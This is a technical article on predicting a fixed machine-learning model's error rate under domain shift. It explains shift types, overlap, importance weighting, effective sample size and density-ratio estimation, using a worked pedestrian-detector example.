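# Domain shift and performance prediction: using known or estimated training and operating distributions

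## What a performance prediction assumes about training and operation

Domain shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a machine-learning system and the data it processes in use. Performance prediction under domain shift means estimating how often the system will be right in use, before anyone has checked its answers there. Developers usually split one collection of data, train the model on most of it and test it on the rest, so the score measures performance only under the conditions in which that data was collected. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model trained elsewhere, or a carmaker that takes a vision system to a new country, wants an estimate for the new conditions.

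Researchers use many names for the problem. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected names including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", and proposed "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in training and test. Researchers also use "domain" in different ways. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, found that some use it for a set of inputs with a distribution over them, others for a distribution plus a labelling rule, and others for a labelled sample.

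The training distribution is the distribution from which the training data came. Reference data are labelled cases from that same distribution which the developers held back from training. The operating distribution is the distribution of cases the system encounters in use, and an operating sample is a collection of those cases, usually without correct labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prediction methods, defines the standard task as using labelled reference data to estimate a fixed model's performance on an unlabelled sample from another source, or at least to compute a score that rises and falls with that performance.

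### One model, several risks

The quantity to predict is the risk, the expected loss of a fixed model under a stated distribution. For a model f, a loss function ℓ and a distribution P over inputs X and labels Y,

R_P(f) = E_P[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ].

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the risk is the error rate. A model has a separate risk for each distribution it is evaluated on. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write the risks in the training and target domains as separate expectations of the same loss. Nobody can compute these risks exactly, because the true distributions are unknown. The empirical risk, which is the average loss over sampled cases, estimates the risk only under the distribution that the cases came from.

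A hypothetical pedestrian detector uses single frames from a car's camera to report whether a pedestrian is present. Its error rate depends on the conditions, which occur in different proportions in training and in operation.

| Condition | Error rate | Share in training | Share in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 80% | 50% |
| Rain | 4% | 15% | 20% |
| Night | 12% | 5% | 30% |

The error rate on the training mix is 0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.0%. The error rate on the operating mix is 0.50 × 1% + 0.20 × 4% + 0.30 × 12% = 4.9%. Both sums use the same model with the same error rate in each condition. Night frames account for 0.6 of the 2.0 percentage points in training and 3.6 of the 4.9 in operation.

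The second sum is a prediction, and it assumes that the average loss within each condition is the same in operation as in training. Suppose the training nights were all on lit streets and the operating nights are on country roads, where the detector's error rate rises to 20%. Even with the correct mix of conditions, the sum then gives an error rate of 4.9%, when the true rate is 7.3%.

### Shared domain and overlap

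Both risks require that the training and operating distributions are defined on the same set of possible inputs and labels, called the shared domain. For the detector, this is every image of the camera's size, paired with "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) also defines the two distributions this way, as joint distributions on one product space of inputs and labels.

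A shared input format for training and operation is a weak requirement. A frame taken in a snowstorm has the same width, height and colour channels as one taken in June, so the detector will return an answer for it. Whether the training data are informative about such frames depends on overlap, the condition that every kind of case that can occur in operation also has positive probability under the training distribution. Houben and colleagues mention a self-driving car that encounters a carnival or a cycling race, where the input format is unchanged but the training set may contain no comparable scene.

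Predicting the operating error requires training data that cover the conditions found in operation. Suppose 2% of the operating frames show snow, replacing daytime frames, and the training data contain no snow. The other 98% of frames contribute 4.88 percentage points of error. The snow frames could contribute anywhere from 0 to 2 points, so the operating error lies between about 4.9% and 6.9%, and the reference data cannot narrow that range.

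Chen and Xia point out that probability theory fixes the distribution of labels given an input only where inputs actually occur. Outside the support of the training distribution (roughly, the region to which it gives any probability), any labelling rule is consistent with that distribution. The change in the labelling rule between training and operation is therefore undefined there, and no amount of sampling can estimate it. Chen and Xia instead pair training inputs with nearby operating inputs and compare the labels within each pair. To derive a bound on the error from these comparisons, they must assume, in place of the missing data, that the model's output and the loss change only gradually from one point to the next.

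Collecting more training data from the same region of the input space does not improve estimates outside that region. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) reports a simulation with five input variables and between 100 and 10,000 training cases. Larger training samples improved the estimate at a test point inside that region. At a point outside it, even with larger training samples, the estimator did no better than one that used only the operating cases.

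Requiring only positive probability is a weak condition, though. A normal distribution gives some density to every number, so any two normal distributions overlap everywhere, however far apart their centres are. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) therefore counts a point as overlapping only if its density exceeds some minimum in both domains. For the same reason, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) requires the importance weight, which is the operating density divided by the training density, to stay below some finite constant. In the detector example, the importance weight is 0.625 for day, 1.33 for rain and 6 for night. The night weight is finite, so it meets this condition, but each night frame in the reference data must count for six times its share of that data.

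Overlap also depends on how finely one describes a case. With three conditions it is easy to check. With whole images it may fail, because a new camera or city leaves traces in every frame. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines the same problem in causal inference, where the two groups are treated and untreated patients. Recording more variables makes it more believable that patients who match on them are comparable, but it also makes matches harder to find. The paper proves that if every case has at least probability η of belonging to each group, no classifier can sort cases into their groups with accuracy above 1 − η. For performance prediction, this means that if a simple classifier can tell operating frames from training frames almost without error, very little overlap remains at that level of description. Mishra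 and Liu use such a classifier instead of estimating the densities, which is hard for high-dimensional data.

### Which part of the distribution moves

Where overlap holds, a prediction still needs something that stays the same. The usual way to say what stays is to split the joint distribution into two factors, which one can do in either order:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

The two forms are mathematically equivalent. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), the first suits problems in which the inputs cause the label, and the second suits problems in which the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

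Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of a model that uses recent smoking habits to estimate a person's risk of lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk that goes with a given habit.

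In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. In the standard example, the share of spam in email rises, but spam and legitimate messages each look the same as before.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Storkey mentions inflation, which changes what a sum of money is worth. If a lender's model takes income in dollars, applicants with the same income some years later can afford less and are less likely to repay.

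These definitions can overlap. Suppose a spam filter flags every message containing a phrase that occurs in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. If 20% of the training mail is spam, a message with the phrase has a 67% probability of being spam. If the spam share rises to 50% and nothing else changes, that probability becomes 89%. This pure label shift has also changed P(y|x), though the new value can be calculated from the new class frequencies using Bayes's rule. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use narrower definitions to avoid counting the same change twice. They restrict covariate shift to cases where inputs cause labels, label shift to cases where labels cause inputs, and concept shift to cases where the distribution of the cause stays fixed.

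All three can happen at once. Suppose the detector moves from a suburb to the nightlife district of a foreign city. Most frames are now dark, which changes P(x). Pedestrians appear in far more frames, which changes P(y). The new operator also counts people on electric scooters as pedestrians, which the original labellers did not, and this changes P(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote that they "currently consider" cases in which both factors change "impossible to solve". *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) addresses some of these cases, namely joint changes that can be described as a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. A new labelling rule for scooters need not belong to this restricted class.

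Without labels, the operating sample generally does not show which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, in its setting, covariate shift and label shift are impossible to distinguish from the data alone, and Ulichney and Coston likewise say that nobody can directly test whether P(y|x) is unchanged using the observed data. The choice of assumption affects the predicted error rate. Suppose the spam filter's phrase turns up in 45% of operating messages, against 24% in training. Under label shift, the spam share must have risen to 50%, and the filter's error rate goes from 12% to 15%. Under covariate shift, the spam share is about 33% and the error rate about 18%. Both assumptions fit the sample. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) notes more generally that estimates under the two assumptions tend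 to differ conspicuously. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how the data arise, for instance that a spam campaign has begun.

The detector's changing mix of day, rain and night is what Storkey calls source component shift, in which the data come from several sources whose proportions vary. He suspects this is the most common kind of shift. The detector's shift is also covariate shift if the condition is visible in each frame and the rule for what counts as a pedestrian stays the same.

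### How well anyone knows the two distributions

Developers know a distribution by design when they chose the rule that produced the data. In Storkey's example, one class is rare, so developers discard examples of the common class until the training set is balanced. They know how much they discarded and can correct for it. A team that filmed to a quota of 80% day, 15% rain and 5% night also knows its training mix by design. But this knowledge covers only what the quota fixed, which includes the share of night frames but not whether they all come from lit streets.

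Estimating the operating mix from a sample adds sampling error. If the carmaker draws 400 operating frames and 30% are night, the standard error of that share is about 2.3 percentage points. Moving one point of the mix from day to night adds 0.11 points to the predicted error, so two standard errors either way give a prediction between about 4.4% and 5.4%. This range assumes independent frames, but consecutive frames from one drive resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. The sample may also be skewed in a way that its size does not reveal. Storkey points out that sensors may fail most often in extreme conditions, so a camera that cuts out in heavy rain will make the operating mix look drier than it is. Labels can also be selective: in the medical settings that Ulichney and Coston study, a patient's outcome is known only if a doctor ordered the test, so even the reference data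 are an incomplete record of the hospital they came from.

When there is no sample, people specify the distribution from domain knowledge, such as traffic counts, weather records and the judgement of those who run the service. An operational profile states which demands a system will receive and how often. Some cases are intermediate. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026), for example, works from published summaries of a population without individual records, and recommends judging overlap from those summaries and from knowledge of the study designs. A specified distribution has no standard error, and any condition people forgot to include gets a share of zero. An expert who puts day at 60%, rain at 20% and night at 20% will predict 3.8% for the detector, and the calculation will not show that the true figure is 4.9%.

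The developer often knows the training distribution, although data cleaning can remove cases nobody counted, and large collections may include sources about which the developer knows little. An outside assessor, such as a regulator or a purchaser, may receive only the model and a headline score, which does not determine the operating error. For example, a second detector with error rates of 1.5% by day, 4% in rain and 4% at night would also score 2.0% on the training mix, but in operation it would err on about 2.8% of frames, compared with 4.9% for the first. The assessor needs the error rate for each condition or, failing that, their own labelled cases with the conditions recorded. The calculation does not require access to the model's internals. The assessor's cases replace the developer's reference data, so they are the cases that need to overlap with the operating distribution.

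## Reweighting test results when both distributions are known

The 4.9% prediction for the pedestrian detector came from adding up error rates by condition, which works when cases fall into a few groups. But an input such as blood pressure varies continuously, so there may be no two reference cases with the same value. Importance weighting makes the same prediction case by case, weighting each reference case by how much more or less often such cases occur in operation than in the reference data.

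*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) uses these weights to fit models. With plenty of data, weighting changes the fitted model only if the model is too simple to express the true relation between inputs and labels. But when a fixed model is tested, the weights affect the results whenever its errors are more common on inputs whose frequency has changed.

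### From a training average to an operating risk

Write P_tr for the training distribution and P_op for the operating distribution. The operating risk of a model f is

R_op(f) = Σ_x P_op(x) Σ_y P_op(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y).

Nobody has labels from operation, so P_op(y|x) is unknown. Under covariate shift it equals P_tr(y|x), which can take its place:

R_op(f) = Σ_x P_op(x) Σ_y P_tr(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y).

The next step multiplies and divides each term by P_tr(x). This requires overlap, because P_tr(x) must be above zero wherever P_op(x) is:

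R_op(f) = Σ_x P_tr(x) · [P_op(x) / P_tr(x)] · Σ_y P_tr(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y).

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight w(x), and the rest is an average over the training distribution:

R_op(f) = E_tr[ w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y) ].

For continuous inputs, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, derive this form of the identity from the same two assumptions. To estimate the operating risk, one multiplies the loss on each reference case by its weight and averages the products. The estimate is unbiased if the weights are exact.

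Suppose the detector's reference data are 1,000 frames in the training proportions, with errors at exactly the expected rates.

| Condition | Frames | Errors | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 8 | 0.625 | 5 |
| Rain | 150 | 6 | 1.33 | 8 |
| Night | 50 | 6 | 6 | 36 |

The weighted errors add up to 49 in 1,000 frames, or 4.9%.

The weights average 1 under the training distribution, so the identity is equivalent to R_op = R_tr + Cov_tr(w, ℓ). The predicted change in risk is the covariance between weight and loss, here 2.9 percentage points. If a detector erred equally often in all three conditions, the covariance would be zero and its predicted error rate would be the same for any mix.

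A random draw of 1,000 frames will rarely match the training proportions exactly. If it contains 810 day, 150 rain and 40 night frames, the weights add up to only 946. Dividing by 1,000 would then give an error rate of 94.6% for a model that is wrong every time. Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects this and also works when the ratio is known only up to a constant factor. It introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

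### New cameras and an unchanged prediction

In the detector calculation, x is the recorded condition, and the weights don't depend on the image. The first assumption is again that the average loss within each condition stays the same. Suppose the carmaker fits new cameras that produce noisier pictures in the dark, and the detector's night error rate rises to 20%, as it did on the country roads in the previous section. The true operating error rate is again 7.3%, but the weighted average is still 4.9% because the reference frames came from the old cameras.

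The gap is the change in error rate within each condition, averaged over the operating mix. Here it is 0.30 × 8 = 2.4 percentage points. The calculation can't reveal this gap because neither the weights nor the reference losses depend on how the new cameras affect the error rate.

If x is the whole image, P(y|x) may be unchanged, because a pedestrian in a noisy picture is still a pedestrian. But the new cameras produce images that the old ones almost never did, so there is little or no overlap. Describing x in more detail changes which assumption fails, but the reference data still contain little or no evidence about the new images.

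### The cost in precision

Even when both assumptions hold, the prediction depends heavily on a few frames. Six errors in the 50 night frames account for 3.6 of the 4.9 percentage points. One more night error would add 0.6 points to the prediction, while one more day error would add about 0.06.

When the number of frames in each condition is fixed, the variance of the prediction is

Σ_c P_op(c)² e_c (1 − e_c) / n_c,

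where e_c is the error rate in condition c and n_c the number of reference frames. The standard error comes to 1.4 percentage points, and the night frames account for 93% of the variance. If the frames are a random draw, so that the number of night frames also varies, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

With 1,000 labelled operating cases, the standard error would be √(0.049 × 0.951 / 1,000), or 0.7 points. About 230 labelled operating cases would match the precision of the 1,000 reference cases, without relying on either assumption. An assessor who can label a few hundred operating frames should compare that option with reweighting a much larger old test set.

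A larger reference set reduces the standard error but does not account for the new cameras. With 100,000 reference frames, the range within two standard errors of the estimate is 4.6% to 5.2%, far below the true 7.3%.

Assessors can also reduce the standard error by choosing which frames to label. With 267 day, 210 rain and 523 night frames, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, slightly lower than 1,000 random operating cases would give. Night frames make up an even larger share of this set than of the operating mix, because the night error rate is the hardest of the three to estimate precisely.

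Another common remedy is to cap the largest weights. Capping the night weight at 3 would lower the standard error from 1.4 to 0.8 points, but the prediction would fall to 3.1%, 1.8 points too low. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) tried capping in a simulation where they used the weights to train a classifier. It made no difference until they capped the largest 1% of weights, and then the results got worse. They expect capping to help less when large weights reflect a real difference between the distributions than when the large weights come from errors in estimating the ratio.

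### Effective sample size

The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision as a number of cases. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, a 2026 paper, defines it through the ratio of two variances, following older work on simulation. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, write this definition as

ESS = n × (variance with n operating cases) / (variance with n weighted cases).

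By this definition the 1,000 reference frames are worth about 230 operating frames. But the variances depend on the error rates that the assessor is trying to estimate, so most people use an approximation that needs only the weights:

ESS ≈ (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

For the detector, the sum of the weights is 1,000 and the sum of their squares is about 2,379. The approximation gives 420 cases, or 42% of the sample, which is nearly twice the true figure.

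The difference arises because the approximation does not depend on the losses. Elvira and colleagues show that its derivation uses two Taylor approximations, the second of which discards a term linking the weights to the squared deviations of the losses from their mean. That term is large for the detector because errors are most common among the night frames, which have the largest weights. The second detector from the previous section, with error rates of 1.5%, 4% and 4%, has the same weights and so the same approximate 42%, but its reference data are worth about 32% of an operating sample.

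The approximation can also be too low. It never exceeds n, but the 1,000 frames chosen to include 523 from the night give as precise an estimate as about 1,340 random operating frames. The formula gives 770. For cases like these, Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the loss before applying the formula. For the original detector, the 20 observed errors are then equivalent to about 10 equally weighted ones. A rate based on 10 errors has a relative standard error of roughly 30%, and 30% of 4.9% is about 1.5 percentage points, which agrees with the direct calculation.

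A high effective sample size also doesn't guarantee a good estimate. If the training and operating distributions are identical, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is n, the number of test cases. But a model that errs once in 10,000 cases will still probably show no errors in a test of 1,000.

With more and more reference cases, the approximate fraction settles at 1 / E_tr[w²]. Maia Polo and Vicente express this population value through the Rényi divergence of order 2, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

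D₂(P_op ‖ P_tr) = log E_tr[w²], so ESS / n → exp(−D₂).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. For the detector, E_tr[w²] is 2.38, so D₂ is 0.87 and the fraction is again 42%. An assessor who knows both distributions can calculate this fraction before collecting any labels.

### A guarantee for one fixed model

Cortes and colleagues use the same second moment to bound the operating risk. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, let M be the largest possible weight, and let the n reference cases be independent draws from the training distribution. For one fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

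R_op ≤ weighted average loss + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √( 2 E_tr[w²] log(1/δ) / n ).

For the detector, with 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the two added terms total 13.1 percentage points, so a measured 4.9% guarantees only that the operating error rate is at most 18.0%. A normal approximation would put the upper limit near 7.4%, but without a strict guarantee.

Most of the difference comes from using E_tr[w²], which is 2.38, instead of the second moment of the weighted loss, which is 0.23. The two are equal only for a model that is wrong every time. Putting the true variance into Bernstein's inequality, from which the bound follows, lowers the limit to about 9.2%. In practice that variance is unknown too, but Cortes and colleagues also give versions of the bound that tighten when the model's risk is low.

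When the weights are unbounded, Cortes and colleagues still obtain a bound as long as E_tr[w²] is finite, but the margin shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the margin then takes more than six times as many cases, instead of four times as many.

### How dimension uses up the sample

With continuous inputs, a modest shift can leave very little of the sample. Suppose one input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and in operation the mean moves to λ. The weight is

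w(x) = exp(λx − λ²/2).

Averaging this over the operating distribution gives exp(λ²), which equals E_tr[w²]. The effective fraction is therefore exp(−λ²). For a shift of one standard deviation it is exp(−1), or 37%.

With d independent inputs that all shift by λ, the weights multiply and the fraction becomes exp(−dλ²). Ten inputs that each shift by one standard deviation reduce it to exp(−10), or 0.0045%. A million reference cases would then have an effective sample size of about 45, even though each input has shifted only moderately and the two distributions overlap everywhere.

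A change in spread can be worse. Cortes and colleagues show that for normal distributions, E_tr[w²] is infinite once the operating standard deviation reaches about 1.41 times the training standard deviation, which makes the population effective fraction zero. In a two-dimensional simulation, they gave the training data 0.3 times the operating spread and used importance weights to choose a classifier. Its error rate was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points. When they gave the training data 0.75 times the operating spread, the error fell fairly quickly as the training set grew.

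Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features cannot raise the population effective sample size. This is because the weight for a coarse description is the training average of the finer weights inside it, and averaging numbers cannot raise their mean square. How much the effective sample size falls depends on which cases the new feature separates.

Suppose the developers also record street lighting and find that a tenth of the night frames in training come from unlit roads. Lit nights make up 4.5% of training and 10% of operation, while unlit nights make up 0.5% and 20%. Weights of 2.2 for lit nights and 40 for unlit nights replace the single night weight of 6. The effective fraction falls from 42% to 11%, and five of the 1,000 reference frames now represent a fifth of all operating frames.

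Leaving lighting out would keep the 42%, but the prediction would be wrong if the detector errs more often on unlit roads. Maia Polo and Vicente raise the same concern about reducing the number of features, which is that P(y|x) may differ between the two distributions when x includes only the remaining features. A feature can be safely dropped if the loss doesn't depend on it given the others. If only one of the ten shifted inputs affects the error rate, weighting on that input alone leaves 37% of the sample instead of 0.0045%.

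Maia Polo and Vicente also tested this on ten real datasets, adding random noise features to those with fewer than 32 features and creating shifts that left an effective fraction below 1%. Decision trees trained on a few selected features with estimated weights often did much better than trees trained on all the features with the true weights. The added noise favors dropping features, and the experiment concerned training rather than testing. Still, the results show that knowing the exact ratio is not enough when there are many inputs.

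### Why two sample-size criteria disagree

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, reach a much smaller number for the same ten inputs. They show that a weighted average becomes accurate at a sample size of roughly exp(KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the operating distribution from the training distribution:

KL = E_op[ log w ].

If d independent normal inputs each shift by λ standard deviations, the KL divergence is dλ²/2. For ten inputs that each shift by one standard deviation, the divergence is 5, and exp(5) is about 148. By the variance criterion, matching one operating case takes exp(10), or about 22,000, reference cases.

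The variance criterion uses the operating average of w, which a few very large weights can dominate. In the ten-input example, half of that average comes from fewer than one operating case in a thousand. Most reference samples contain no such case, and their estimates can still be close to the truth. The rare sample that contains one gives an estimate that is far too high, which inflates the variance. The KL criterion averages log w, which grows much more slowly than w, so it describes the error in a typical sample. It never requires more cases than the variance criterion.

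Even so, 148 cases would not be enough here. Chatterjee and Diaconis state their result with a margin for how much log w varies among operating cases. Its standard deviation in this example is 3.2, so the margin is a factor of about 24 either way, or from 6 to 3,500 cases. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) give an exact condition for estimating the probability of an event in a sequence of increasingly hard problems. The estimate converges, relative to the true value, if and only if the weight of a random operating case in which the event occurs, divided by the event's probability, becomes negligible compared with n. If the event covers every operating case, its probability is 1 and the condition concerns the weight alone. If log w can then exceed its mean by any multiple of its variation, log n must exceed KL by an amount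 that grows faster than that variation.

The ten-input example is far from meeting that condition at n = 148. Half of all operating cases have weights above 148, and a sample of 148 reference cases has only about an 11% chance of containing any of them. Even with 22,000 reference cases, about 6% of operating cases have weights larger than the sample size.

The criterion also needs adjusting when errors are rare. For the three-condition detector, exp(KL) is only 1.4, but one or two frames are too few to estimate a 4.9% error rate. The theorem concerns absolute error, and an estimate of zero is already within 4.9 points of the truth. For accuracy relative to a small probability, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the operating distribution with the distribution of operating cases in which the event occurs. If the event is a detector error, exp(KL) becomes about 76. As before, this is roughly the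 sample size at which estimates begin to work, and at 1,000 cases the standard error is still nearly a third of the predicted rate.

Checks based on the sample can miss these problems because the sample may not contain the largest weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis drew up to a million values from a binomial distribution with 100 trials and success probability 0.5, and weighted them to represent a success probability of 0.7. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, giving a false impression of accuracy. They propose checking the largest weight's share of the total, with 1% as a possible threshold, but they also construct a case in which this check fails. In that case, half of the operating probability falls on one value that is very rare in training. Until that value appears, every weight in the sample is 0.5, so the largest share is small and the approximate effective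 sample size equals n. An assessor who knows both distributions can avoid this problem by calculating E_tr[w²] and the spread of log w directly from them.

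## Estimating the ratio of the two distributions from samples

The weights in the previous section came from two known distributions. More often, an assessor has only the reference data and an operating sample, and must estimate the weights from them. Any error in the estimated weights affects the predicted error rate. The prediction still assumes covariate shift and overlap.

The obvious method is to estimate the two densities separately and divide the operating density by the training density to get the weight. Division magnifies errors where training cases are rare, and those cases often have the largest weights. For example, a single normally distributed input has standard deviation 1, and its mean moves from 0 in training to 1 in operation. At x = 3, the training density is 0.0044, the operating density is 0.054 and the weight is 12.2. If the estimate of the training density is too low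 by 0.002, the weight becomes about 22. The same error at x = 0, where the training density is 0.399, moves the weight only from 0.607 to 0.610.

Estimating two densities can also be much harder than estimating their ratio. The density of camera images is extremely complicated, but if operating frames differ from training frames only in how many are dark, the ratio depends on brightness alone. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) reports that direct estimation of the ratio became the dominant strategy in work on covariate shift.

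### Three criteria for fitting the ratio directly

Kernel mean matching chooses one weight per reference case so that the weighted reference data have the same average features as the operating sample. With n reference inputs x_i, m operating inputs x'_j and a feature map Φ that turns an input into a list of numbers, it minimises

‖ (1/n) Σ_i β_i Φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ_j Φ(x'_j) ‖²

over weights β_i between 0 and some limit B. According to Lam, Li and Prusty (2020), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, users normally also require the weights to average close to 1. If the pedestrian detector's features are three indicators for day, rain and night, and the samples have the exact proportions, the averages match at the weights 0.625, 1.33 and 6. For richer inputs, a kernel (a function that measures how similar two inputs are) takes the place of a very long or infinite feature list.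 The optimisation has one variable for each reference case, which makes it slow on large datasets. Lam and colleagues add that when operating cases lie where reference cases are few, most weights shrink towards zero and the rest become huge.

KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, fits a function g to the ratio by minimising the KL divergence of the operating distribution from the reweighted training distribution g · P_tr. Only the term −E_op[log g] in that divergence depends on g, so KLIEP maximises the average of log g over the operating sample, while requiring g to average 1 over the training sample. Without this constraint, making every weight larger would always increase the average of log g.

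Least-squares fitting, whose best-known version is uLSIF, minimises the mean squared error of the weights under the training distribution. This seems to require the true weights w, but Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, show how expanding the square removes them:

E_tr[(g − w)²] = E_tr[g²] − 2 E_tr[g w] + E_tr[w²] = E_tr[g²] − 2 E_op[g] + constant.

We can estimate both remaining averages from the two samples. For the detector's night weight, we minimise 0.05g² − 0.60g, which is lowest at g = 6. If g is a sum of fixed functions with adjustable coefficients, the solution has a closed form.

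With three conditions and exact proportions, all three criteria give the same weights. They can differ when the samples are small or when the fitted function is too simple to express the ratio. None of them uses the model's losses. For example, least squares penalizes an error of 1 in the night weight and an error of 0.25 in the day weight equally, because 0.05 × 1² equals 0.80 × 0.25². But the first changes the detector's predicted error rate by 0.6 percentage points and the second by 0.2.

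### Weights from a domain classifier

A fourth method trains a classifier to tell reference inputs from operating inputs and converts its output into a weight. Pool the n reference inputs with the m operating inputs, and let c(x) be the probability that a pooled case with input x came from operation. By Bayes's rule,

c(x) = m P_op(x) / [ m P_op(x) + n P_tr(x) ].

The odds c(x) / (1 − c(x)) therefore equal (m/n) · P_op(x) / P_tr(x), which gives

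w(x) = (n/m) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

Suppose the carmaker has the 1,000 reference frames and 400 operating frames in the true operating proportions, so that n/m is 2.5.

| Condition | Reference frames | Operating frames | c | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 200 | 0.200 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Rain | 150 | 80 | 0.348 | 0.533 | 1.33 |
| Night | 50 | 120 | 0.706 | 2.4 | 6 |

Leaving out the factor of 2.5 and averaging the weighted losses over 1,000 frames gives a predicted error rate of 2.0% instead of 4.9%. The error rate on the training mix also happens to be 2.0%, so the shift would wrongly appear harmless. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000 cancels the missing factor. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a correction by drawing each classifier training case from either domain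 with equal probability, so that the ideal log-odds are exactly log w(x).

The classifier needs to output accurate probabilities, not just classify most cases correctly. If it outputs 0.75 for night frames instead of 0.706, the night weight becomes 7.5 and the predicted error rate becomes 5.8%. Small errors change the weight even more when outputs are near 1, as 0.99 and 0.995 correspond to weights of about 250 and 500. A flexible classifier can also memorise which sample each case came from and push its outputs towards 0 and 1. Cross-fitting guards against this by splitting the data into parts and weighting each part with a classifier trained on the others.

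### From weight errors to prediction errors

Let ŵ be the estimated weights. As the reference data grow, the weighted average loss settles at E_tr[ŵ ℓ], whereas the operating risk is E_tr[w ℓ]. Enabe and Provasi write the bias as the difference between them and bound it for a loss between 0 and 1:

| E_tr[(w − ŵ) ℓ] | ≤ E_tr| w − ŵ |.

The bias is thus at most the average absolute error of the weights under the training distribution. Adding reference cases reduces this bias only if it also improves the weights.

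Suppose the estimated weights for the detector are 0.6875 for day, 1.33 for rain and 5 for night. The predicted error rate is then 4.35%, which is 0.55 percentage points too low. The average absolute error of the weights is 0.80 × 0.0625 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.10, so the bound allows a bias of up to 10 points. Because the estimated and true weights both average 1, subtracting ½ from the loss leaves the bias unchanged and halves the bound to 5 points. Enabe and Provasi also give a version that multiplies the root-mean-square error of the weights by the root-mean-square loss. Here that product is 0.23 × 0.14, or 3.3 points, because the detector rarely makes errors on the training mix. All of these bounds depend on the true weights, so an assessor with only samples can't calculate them without further assumptions.

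### Clipping and ratios without an upper limit

Clipping means capping the largest weights. The previous section's cap of 3 on the night weight gave a bias of 1.8 points and a standard error of 0.8. The combined error, √(bias² + variance), is 2.0 points with that cap and 1.4 without one. A cap of 5 does slightly better than no cap, with a bias of 0.6 points, a standard error of 1.2 and a combined error of 1.3. With 100,000 reference frames, the standard error without a cap is only 0.14 points but a cap of 5 still adds a bias of 0.6, so a sensible cap is higher for larger samples.

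For many pairs of distributions, the true weights have no upper limit. Xu and colleagues mention two gamma distributions whose ratio at x is x. Much of the earlier theory assumed bounded weights, so it did not cover this case. Xu and colleagues prove nearly optimal error rates for neural networks that estimate unbounded ratios with a least-squares or logistic loss, letting the limit on the network's output grow with the sample size. They assume that the probability of a very large weight under the training distribution falls at least exponentially as the weight grows. The gamma example meets this condition, but the shifted normal distribution does not, because its lognormal weights have a heavier tail.

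A less demanding tail condition appears in Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, which requires only that some moment of the weights above the second be finite. The method compares the operating distribution with an equal mixture of both distributions, or another fixed mixture. With equal shares this relative ratio is

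φ = w / (½w + ½),

and it never exceeds 2, so a smooth bounded function can approximate it. The method then truncates the estimate and converts it back into a weight. Truncation is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors. Night frames from unlit roads have a weight of 40 and a relative ratio of 1.95, and an estimate 0.02 too low turns the 40 into 28. The convergence results also require φ to be smooth in a precise sense.

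Xu and colleagues also find that a regression model trained without the weights can still do well in operation if the weights' tail is light enough. In some simulations, such a model beat models trained with the exact weights. This result is about training, though. In a test of the fixed detector, the unweighted average would still be 2.0%, however light the tail.

### Adding a model of the loss

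An assessor can also fit a model q(x) that predicts the loss from the input, then average its predictions over the operating sample. This avoids weights altogether but carries over any error in q. Doubly robust estimation uses both, applying the weights only to the part of the loss that q fails to predict:

(1/m) Σ_j q(x'_j) + (1/n) Σ_i ŵ(x_i) [ ℓ_i − q(x_i) ].

If μ(x) is the true expected loss at x, the bias of this estimate is

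E_tr[ (ŵ − w)(μ − q) ].

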